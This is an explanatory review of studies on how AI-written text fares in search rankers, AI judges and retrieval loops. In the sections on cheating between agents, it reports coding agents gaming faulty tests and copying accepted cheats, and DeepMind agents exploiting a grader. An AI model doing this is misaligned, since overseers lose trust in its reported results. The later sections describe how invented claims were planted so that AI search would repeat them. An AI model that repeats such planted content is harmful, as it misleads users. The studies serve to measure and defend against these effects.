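Researchers test whether rankers favour AI text as such by comparing a human text with an AI version of the same content. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 rewrite about 5,000 scientific abstracts and 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Human judges compared 50 pairs from each collection and found the two versions equally relevant to the query in at least 98% of cases. The researchers then put both versions in one pool.

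The results depended on the type of ranker. A neural ranker turns the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks documents by how closely the numbers match. On the scientific queries, a neural ranker called TAS-B put a relevant AI version first 32% of the time and a relevant human original first 20% of the time. BM25 put originals first more often, at 27% compared with 21% for AI versions. The gap was widest for monoT5, a neural program that reorders the results of an initial search, which put AI versions first 40% of the time and originals 20%. Dai and colleagues named the preference for AI text "source bias".

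*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes source bias to the predictability of AI text. AI text has lower perplexity than human text, meaning that language models can predict it more easily, and developers build neural rankers on language models. When the researchers rewrote documents with varying amounts of randomness, the more predictable versions received higher relevance scores. They then used a statistical method to separate the effect of predictability from that of content, and found that predictability had a significant effect in 10 of 18 combinations of ranker and dataset, but in only one of the six that used a collection of scientific papers. They nevertheless concluded that the bias is inherent in rankers of this type.

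Two papers from 2026 dispute that conclusion. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result, but noticed that every neural ranker in it had been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people have marked which passages are relevant to which queries. So they tested rankers before and after that training. On the scientific queries, a ranker called Contriever put the human version first more often before the training (28% to 23%) and the AI version first more often afterwards (31% to 24%). Another ranker, E5, strongly favoured AI text on one dataset and human text on the other before the training, and favoured AI text on both afterwards. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the rankers' internal representations and found that it matched relevance about as well as chance.

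Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion in a larger test of 13 rankers on 14 datasets. The five rankers trained on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of ranker and dataset, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The other eight gave mixed results. The paper proposes that the bias comes from the labels. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. AI rewrites have both traits, so a ranker that learns to treat them as signs of relevance can favour AI text. Predictability alone explains little, because its correlation with the rankers' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03. The bias shrank when Huang and colleagues balanced the training examples or removed the matching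 component from the rankers' numbers.

A preference for AI text may be one case of a broader preference for certain kinds of document. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) argues that neural rankers learn from relevance labels which kinds of document are usually relevant, whatever the query, and that this makes relevant documents of other kinds harder to find. An informal human page could therefore rank below a polished one by any author.

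Many research rankers therefore show source bias, but it comes from training that developers can change. When Xion and Nejdl trained rankers on AI-written versions of documents, the rankers developed a pronounced preference for AI text. This preference might grow if developers train future rankers on web pages that are increasingly AI text. None of these experiments tested the ranking systems of commercial search engines, which can also use signals such as links from other sites.

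Whether keyword search favours human or AI text can depend on who writes the query. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three similar formulas on human documents and AI rewrites. The formulas ranked the human documents higher for queries that people had written, but ranked the AI rewrites higher when GPT-4 rephrased the queries, because the rephrased queries matched the rewrites' vocabulary more closely. AI agents usually write their own search queries, so as they do more of the searching, keyword search could shift towards AI text even if the ranker and the documents stay the same.

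Rewriting tests also leave out the advantage of having a model write a page for one particular query, which matters on the web. In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025), such pages typically ranked above existing relevant documents under both keyword and neural ranking. This fits the amplification that Yu and colleagues found with BM25, which has no built-in preference for AI text.

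### Feeding answers back into the pool

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these experiments to run the full loop repeatedly, two years before the term "retrieval collapse" appeared. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four question-answering collections and had five language models, including GPT-3.5, answer them. In the first round, the models answered without search results, and the researchers added the answers to a pool of human documents. In later rounds, the models answered using search results, and the researchers removed phrases that gave away the answers' origin before adding them to the pool.

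AI text quickly displaced human text in the search results. After the first round, with five AI texts per question in the pool, neural rankers used alone filled between 65% and 86% of the top five places with AI text, depending on the ranker and the collection. BM25 filled between 20% and 58%. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top fifty results.

That last figure partly reflects the experiment's design. If each of the five models added one text per question in every round, the pool would have held fifty AI texts for each question after ten rounds, enough to fill the top fifty results. Each of those texts answered that exact question, and no person added anything during the ten rounds. Neural and keyword rankers did little to hold back such texts, but how quickly the texts filled the top results depends on how many the researchers chose to add.

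Average answer accuracy stayed about level, as it later did for Yu and colleagues. But when Chen and colleagues looked at individual questions, they found that almost all the top results came to contain the right answer if a model had answered correctly, and almost none did if it had answered incorrectly. In the second case, AI texts had pushed down the human documents that could have corrected the model. After the first few rounds, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. Errors can therefore become harder to correct by searching even when average accuracy holds steady.

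Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, published in August 2026 with an academic version titled *RAG Collapse*, used newer models and studied variety instead of accuracy. Its 1,019 questions had no single right answer. Some called for a list of named things, such as the best Twitch streamers, and others called for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The starting sources were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the same questions.

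In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its sources. It then expanded one or more of the answers into an online article, under instructions not to change the content, and the article became a possible source for the next round. Graphite ran three versions of this:

- The model's own articles replaced every source after each round.
- One article replaced one original source in each round.
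- One article joined a growing pool in each round, and a search tool chose passages from the pool.

The version with a search tool is the most realistic, because the articles had to compete for a place among the sources.

Graphite counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and an advice question as collapsed when a model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Some questions met the definition before the model had read any of its own articles, so the change during a simulation is more informative. In the largest test, which used the search tool on 742 list questions, the collapsed share rose from 7% to 74%. Control runs without the model's own articles showed no collapse.

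A small amount of recycled text had a large effect. In the one-at-a-time version, the share of list questions that were collapsed rose from 3% to 23% after a single article replaced a source. When articles replaced every source at once, the share after the same number of rounds was only slightly higher, at 29%.

The answers also converged on arbitrary lists. Nine separate runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of streamers. Even items named in all ten of the first answers dropped out about 7 to 10% of the time. In one run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from appearing in every answer to appearing in none. This resembles the loss of rare cases in model collapse, but it happens faster because the model reads about ten sources instead of a whole training set. Questions whose first answers were longer and more varied resisted convergence better, though the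 correlation was modest.

### How far the Graphite result reaches

The simulation connects all four links, but a script requested each new page on a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't show whether the reproduction number on the real web is above or below 1. It shows what happens to the content of answers if the loop repeats.

*RAG Collapse* also assumes that people stop contributing, because new human pages would add too many unknown quantities to the simulation. A pool could begin with as few as five pages and gain one article per round for up to thirty rounds, with every page answering the same question. A real search index receives other new pages on the same subject, and those could bring back names that the answers had lost. The most useful thing for a follow-up to measure is probably how much new human writing it would take to prevent collapse.

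Some of the design choices made collapse less likely. In 68 trial experiments, Graphite found that collapse came faster with smaller models, longer retrieved passages, and raw answers in place of articles. It kept the settings that slowed collapse. But it did not try prompts written to preserve variety, and it did not filter out near-duplicate pages, as a commercial service might.

Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, it advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search. That advice becomes more valuable if AI answers settle on a fixed set of names, because a place in the set is then worth more. Graphite has released its raw data, so others can check the results. Both Axios and Graphite say the study does not prove that real AI search is collapsing. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining"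 its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, which leaves open whether it already removes pages of this kind.

Convergence is not always harmful. Axios points out that people who ask what time a shop closes want the same correct answer. Graphite excluded such questions, so its collapse rates apply to recommendations and advice, where a range of answers has some value.

### Why a model cites its own pages

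In Graphite's most surprising result, a model that could choose between one of its own articles and the original sources cited its own article 38.9% of the time. It cited each original that a detector classed as AI text 9.4% of the time and each human original 7.4% of the time. AI authorship made little difference to how often a text was cited unless the model itself had written it.

Quality explains part of the gap. GPT-5.2 rated the model's own articles higher for answering the question directly, relevance and thoroughness. But among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. After adjusting for eight quality scores, Graphite estimated that an article's citation rate rose by 26 percentage points if the model had written it, and that being written by AI in general added nothing.

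Graphite interprets this as self-bias, in line with experiments in which AI judges rate their own writing more highly. The article's content could also explain the result. The article states the answer that the model had just given from almost the same sources. If the model is about to give that answer again, the article supports every part of it, and a person's article with the same content might have earned as many citations. Graphite acknowledges that it can't separate content from style. The results of Yu and colleagues are open to the same two explanations, because GPT-5-nano wrote the AI pages, ranked them in one condition, and chose which pages to cite.

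Studies of factual questions found much weaker self-preference. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), models chose between two passages when answering. They favoured the factually correct passage 76 to 78% of the time but their own passage only 54 to 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared condensed versions of the same retrieved documents, some of them made by AI. When the versions kept the same amount of the material needed for the answer, accuracy differed by only one or two points, so an apparent preference for AI versions was due to what they had kept.

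These findings can be consistent with Graphite's. The model has something to check a source against when a question is factual, but not when it is about the best streamers. It may then give more weight to a source that agrees with its first answer. If so, recycled AI text would distort recommendations and opinions more than factual answers.

Labelling sources by author might also change which ones a model relies on. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told models who had written each source. This changed the quality of the models' attributions by 3 to 18%, and the models could favour sources labelled as human-written. A preference for AI text in unlabelled tests may therefore not hold on a web where pages are labelled by origin.

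Graphite did not test what happens when a model reads pages that a competitor's model wrote, which will often be the case on the web. The academic version of its study, *RAG Collapse*, cites a 2025 simulation in which several different models shared one database and became more alike over time. This suggests that convergence does not require a model to read its own pages.

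## Experiments in which AI systems judge or copy other AI systems

When an AI system decides which product to buy or which applicant to interview, it changes what people have reason to write next, whereas the effect of citing an AI-written page may end with one answer. If shoppers ask an AI assistant to choose between two advertisements and it usually picks the one that a language model wrote, sellers who use language models will sell more. Their competitors will start using them too, and the assistant will then be given more AI-written text. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "gate tax" for what people would have to pay for a good writing model to get past an AI gatekeeper.

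In the minimal model, this process would increase e, the number of AI texts that people order, and leave the reproduction number R unchanged. R would rise only if agents wrote and revised the advertisements on their own initiative. Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade as independent businesses and come to deal mostly with one another, which would be closer to a self-sustaining loop.

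### Human and AI descriptions of the same thing

*AI–AI bias* tested only the first step, the choice. The researchers collected 109 product advertisements, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote competing versions. The models received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement for each product, the full text without the abstract for each paper, and only the title and year for each film.

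The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions. The prompts resembled ordinary requests, such as recommending one of two products, and left out who wrote each version. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Thirteen research assistants also chose between versions without knowing who wrote them, with six assistants judging each type of text. Their comparisons included only AI texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

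| Type of text | AI author | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

A rate of 89% would give sellers a strong incentive to have GPT-4 write their advertisements. If two sellers offer equally good products and write their own advertisements, each should win half the time. If one switches to GPT-4, that seller would win 89% of the time, and the other could return to even odds only by switching too.

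Such a preference could reflect better writing rather than bias. Laurito and colleagues argue that people would also respond to better writing, so they treat the rate at which people preferred the AI-written versions as an upper limit on what quality can explain. By that test, quality explains little of the result for products. It could explain much more for papers and films, where people also leaned towards GPT-4's versions. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between the human and AI rates.

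The test is rough, however. The six research assistants were a small sample and were not real customers. They could also say they had no preference, while the models were instructed to pick one. The two film summaries in a pair might not contain the same information. Models might also legitimately favor details that people skim over, such as a complete list of features. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary and add that models may be reacting to signs of an author's social background in human prose.

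### A shared taste for AI text

The same data can show whether models prefer their own writing to other models' writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) calculates how often each model would be expected to choose its own text, given how popular that text was with all five models and how much the choosing model liked AI text in general. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of five points. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time.

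Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question is relevant to the company's business. The analysis uses public data, so others can check it.

The result also bears on Graphite's finding that a model cited its own articles far more often than other sources. In an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions from one retrieved passage and one written by a model, Żatuchin found a preference of about 15 points for the model's own passage. But that passage repeated the model's earlier answer, so the model may have preferred it for agreeing with that answer and not because the model wrote it. In the product test, both texts described the same item, there was no earlier answer to agree with, and models showed no clear preference for their own text. This makes it more likely that Graphite's model cited its own articles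 because they supported the answer it was about to give.

A shared preference for AI-written text could make the feedback loop easier to establish, because text from one company's model would also have an advantage with other companies' systems. If each model preferred only its own prose, AI text would have an advantage only when the model reading it had also written it.

### AI screening of AI-written CVs

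Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested a higher-stakes decision, the screening of job candidates. They took 2,245 human-written CVs from before language models were widely used and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the CV. They then showed a model its own summary and the human one for the same candidate, and asked it to choose the stronger.

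Xu and colleagues measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models had biases of 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o's bias was 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none. The researchers also asked 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs. Three of the large models consistently chose their own summary even where these judges thought the human one was better.

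To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates with two CVs each, and the model picked four of the ten CVs. CVs with a summary written by the model were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so style would probably matter less.

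Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but the comparison with human text can't establish that, because the judging model always wrote the AI summary. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself when the researchers used human judgments to control for quality. A general preference for AI-written text would fit these results about as well. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also describes a preference for applications written by particular AI models, regardless of the candidate's quality.

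An instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the CV reduced the bias, as did a majority vote among the large model and two small ones.

| Judging model | Bias at first | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote worked better partly because the two small models, which had little or no preference for their own text, could outvote the large one. But the small models may also be poor judges of CVs. Xu and colleagues measured how far the bias fell but not whether the panel chose better candidates.

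They also warn of "lock-in", in which applicants adopt the style the dominant model rewards and that style takes over. Their simulation covers only one round of hiring, so it shows the incentive for lock-in but not the process itself.

### Null results and newer models

AI judges do not prefer AI text in every task. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges of literary style chose the AI version 49.5% of the time when they did not know who wrote each version. That fell to 41% when a label correctly credited an award-winning AI, and rose to 61% when a label wrongly credited a human. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 AI judges compared their own answers with another model's answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

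All the models in the product and CV experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may choose differently. In related tests, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models' stated trust in algorithms and human experts did not match their bets on them. The mismatch reversed when the researchers repeated the tests on newer models in January 2026.

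Newer models may not need labels to recognize AI text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the most advanced models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. That ability could strengthen a preference for AI text if recognition drives the preference, as Xu and colleagues suspect. It could also lead models to rate AI text lower, as the judges of literary style did.

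### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also copy what AI-written text describes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task could not be finished. Cheating meant tailoring code to pass the faulty test.

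The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for about 80% of that total. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

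Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap may arise because a problem that is easy for one agent to cheat on is also easy for its teammates, so Vaid ran another experiment that controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 96% when there was one. The same change raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

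The 44% starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. In another experiment, Vaid traced a similar difference to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, so some of the cheating in teams did not depend on copying.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold in other settings, because an earlier Claude model copied readily in the experiments described in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). Models differed greatly in those experiments, and some almost never copied.

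Some agents copied cheats even after they had been rejected. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats both because the "accepted" label works as permission and because the code shows a method that works. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat.

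For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

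Some of those agents cheated without copying. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in each network (11%) cheated, but only six could have seen it. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate test, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The spread also depended on the problem, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second one.

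### What happens when the source is gone

A self-sustaining behaviour has to continue after its original source has left. The experiment with the planted cheater cannot test this, because the cheater stayed in the networks throughout. Vaid came closer by giving agents a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the earlier cheat was still in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

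Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating persists as code passes from one AI agent to the next. They trained small models until the models learned to cheat automatic tests, then gave examples of the models' code to an agent without that training. That agent's passing code became the examples for the next agent, and so on in chains of six steps, so the original cheater directly influenced only the first step. On the full set of problems, correct solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that an agent could solve honestly no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and increased in some, as agents added increasingly persuasive comments to justify the code.

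The researchers also derived a propagation factor for cheats that are still rare:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of earlier programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that the agent cheats when exactly one of those programs is a cheat, and u is the rate at which it succeeds when none of them is. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of problems honestly and 1.67 if they solve 30%. Solving more problems honestly can therefore stop cheating from spreading, even if agents are just as willing to copy.

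This R measures whether cheats take up a growing share of passing programs. It is not the reproduction number for AI texts, because the experimenters decide how many programs the agents write. A value above 1 shows that a behaviour can sustain itself within work that people have requested.

Ideas can also outlast their source. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used repeated automated selection to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Agents met in pairs, and afterwards each kept its files but not its memory of the conversation. Some messages survived ten such steps. An agent that had stored a message in the file loaded at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of attempts, so the message would keep spreading if each such agent met about two others on average.

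The messages often changed as agents passed them along. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into one about the computer system the agents ran on, so a message can keep spreading after its original claim has disappeared. With some exceptions, the most advanced models were harder to influence. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions almost stopped the spread.

These messages came from a search for whatever spread best, but in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems, a cheat appeared without anyone planting it. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*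 explains that the library stored every accepted proof automatically, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

That library had all four links, and no person requested each new cheat. But people had given the agents a fixed list of problems, so the cheats could not spread further once the list ran out. Exposure to shared cheats may also explain less of the cheating than it appears to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about a real incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, which agents were unlikely to find unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

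### From a shared workspace to the open web

Agents in a shared workspace are almost certain to find one another's work. In these experiments, the record was a file in the agent's own folder, or the examples were already in its instructions. On the web, a page has to rank highly for another agent's query to be found. Even a small obstacle mattered in *Mind Viruses*. When agents saved a message in an ordinary file that they had to open themselves, they passed it on in only 17% of attempts.

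Agents in a workspace also do similar tasks under the same rules, so a trick that works for one usually works for the others. The closest public equivalents are probably code repositories and collections of instructions for agents, where a program that passes an automatic check can become an example for many others. A news article or product page rarely gives another agent something it can reuse so directly.

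Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a more open setting by replacing direct messages with a simulated social media feed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. The same selection methods failed to produce a message that spread. Even when the first agent adopted a message, its own posts diluted it so much that it spread no further.

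## Field tests that planted invented claims on the public web

Researchers and journalists have published invented claims on the open web and then asked AI search services about them, to test how hard it is to get a page into AI answers.

Invented claims let researchers trace a chatbot's answer to its source. If a chatbot recommends a real restaurant, the recommendation could come from any of hundreds of reviews, or from the model's training. If it repeats a statistic that existed nowhere until a researcher published it, the statistic came from the researcher's page or a copy of it. Invented names, report numbers and percentages can all serve as markers in this way. A marker in an answer shows that the planted text changed the answer. Its absence is weaker evidence that the text had no effect, because a system can draw on a text without repeating its most distinctive details.

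Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, used invented markers to test ten AI search platforms (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services). One marker was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, according to a white paper from a nonexistent institute. Before publishing anything, they asked every platform about the protocol. They would go ahead only if fewer than 5% gave any specific fact about it, which with ten platforms means none.

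### Where a new account can post

The researchers first looked for sites that AI search already cites and that anyone can post on. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to each platform and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. On average, about eight of each platform's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish.

They then tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and to post up to 20 harmless items from each account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both steps, and 18 sites reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Some were harder to enter, including Reddit, which required new users to build up a reputation score first, and the news site Toutiao, which required 1,000 followers.

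These counts show that a stranger can often publish on the same domains that AI search cites. Because they count domains rather than individual pages, the cited pages may not come from unknown users. A citation to YouTube, for example, may lead to a broadcaster's channel.

### An invented concept, an opinion and a product

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published 27 articles across nine sites, one per topic on each site. The three topics were the protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers, for which they made up a statistic. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them. They then asked each platform five questions a day about each topic for a week.

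Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles about the protocol within seven days, and the other two, Qwen and DeepSeek, never did. Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, cited them on the first day.

| Topic | Platforms that cited a planted article | Answers that cited one | Answers that contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
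| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only answers a platform gave from the day it first cited one of the articles, so they exclude platforms that never cited one. Across all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

A citation shows only that a system found a page, so the gap between the last two columns matters. Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao cited them in 30 of 35 and repeated a marker in 23, and the repeated markers are much better evidence that it relied on the articles.

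The keyboard result is harder to explain, because its markers rarely appeared even though nobody had written about this keyboard before either. The questions were about whether it suited a given use, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it, and there are plenty of reviews of real keyboards. The number of other pages that could be used to answer a question may therefore matter more than whether the name is new. Liu and colleagues caution that the three topics differed in several ways, so the test can't isolate a single cause.

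### Ten more inventions

To test whether the protocol was a lucky choice, the researchers invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a television show, a theme park and a midnight soya milk stall. They published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three sites that had worked best so far. For a week, they asked each of ten platforms three questions a day about each topic, collecting 210 answers per topic and 2,100 in all.

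Of these answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted page and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. Unlike the percentages in the table, these rates include platforms that never cited anything planted. Calculated the same way, the protocol's rate would be about 37% (129 of a possible 350 answers cited it). The repetition therefore came close to the original result with three posts per topic instead of nine.

Results varied widely by topic, however. An invented photography project reached eight platforms and 58% of answers, while a smart-home device reached three platforms and 22%. The researchers had chosen sites with a record of success and topics with no competition, so a third is probably near the upper end of what someone posting from an unknown account could expect.

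### Where planting failed

DeepSeek did not cite the planted posts on any of the three topics in the main test or the ten in the repetition. It was searching the web, since it had given citations for 87% of the questions in the first stage. Those citations were spread more widely than any other platform's, with about a fifth going to its top 20 domains, compared with 71% for Baidu's Wenxin. A post on any one site may therefore have had less chance of appearing in DeepSeek's answers, though nobody tested this explanation. Slow indexing could also explain the result, since measurements in the repetition stopped after a week.

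One of the ten topics, a storage box for scented products, failed on every platform. Liu and colleagues examined the answers and concluded that the platforms had probably misread the box's unusual name or changed it to something else, so their searches never led to the planted pages.

The choice of site also made a large difference. For five obscure but real travel destinations, the researchers wrote matched pairs of articles and put one from each pair on a site that AI search often cites and the other on a site it rarely or never cites. The first citation or marker came from the often-cited site every time. None of the other sites produced either with fewer than 20 posts. A self-hosted WordPress blog received no citations within a week, even after 40 posts.

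Publishing more articles on a good site increased citations, but less than proportionally. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented products. The product with one article received 24 citations across the ten platforms, and the product with 20 received 128, about five times as many. Differences between the products may explain part of that increase. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

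These failures make it harder for the loop to sustain itself. An agent that publishes hundreds of pages on a new blog may add almost nothing to what other systems find. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was most common on poorly connected sites like these. The reproduction number for those pages could be close to zero even while the number of pages grows quickly.

### Buying a place in an AI answer

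Companies now sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of publishing material designed to appear in AI answers. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised entry prices in the English-language market ranging from $29 to $2,500 a month. The providers' claims of success are advertising, so the researchers bought the service once to see what happened.

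Researchers paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote "PedoSAT", an imaging technique they had made up. The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, and at 19:44 Doubao cited one of them in an answer that included the invented details. The vendor used accounts that had already posted about unrelated commercial subjects. This may be how it placed four posts on Toutiao, which the researchers' new accounts could not use.

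The purchase shows that, for very little money, a person can buy everything needed to get an invented claim into an AI answer. But a single purchase can't show how often such services work, and the researchers confirmed the effect on only one platform.

China's state broadcaster staged a similar demonstration for its annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider used GEO software bought on an ordinary shopping site to promote a nonexistent smartwatch, the "Apollo-9", with AI-written reviews credited to fictional customers and experts. One popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several recommended it three days later. China Daily reported that its supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a somewhat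 slower result, with more than ten fake articles leading two AI models to rank the product highly within days.

Chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 in answer to general questions, where it competed with real products. That makes it a harder test than the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and the result goes further than the one Liu and colleagues got with their keyboard. But television producers choose demonstrations for their effect, and these accounts omit how many questions or chatbots it took to get the result.

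### Two false stories on personal websites

Although the WordPress blog failed, a claim planted on a personal site can succeed. Lily Ray, a consultant on search engine optimization (getting pages to rank highly), describes one case in *The AI Slop Loop*. In January 2026, she published an AI-generated article on her blog about a Google ranking update that had never happened. As a marker, the article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, presented the update as real and repeated the pizza detail. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements.

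Many sites link to Ray's blog, which might have given it an advantage. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, therefore tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic. His article, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put him first. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not accept it, according to a passage from Germain's BBC article that Ray quotes.

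Germain also invented a list of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's summary named two of his fictional officers and described their routines.

Competing pages may explain why the WordPress result was different. The blog's 40 posts described a real destination that other pages also covered, while nobody else had ranked journalists by their appetite for hot dogs. Ray and Germain also looked mainly at Google and ChatGPT, and published accounts of tests that worked. Journalists have less reason to write about a planted claim that no chatbot picks up.

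### Topics with few competing sources

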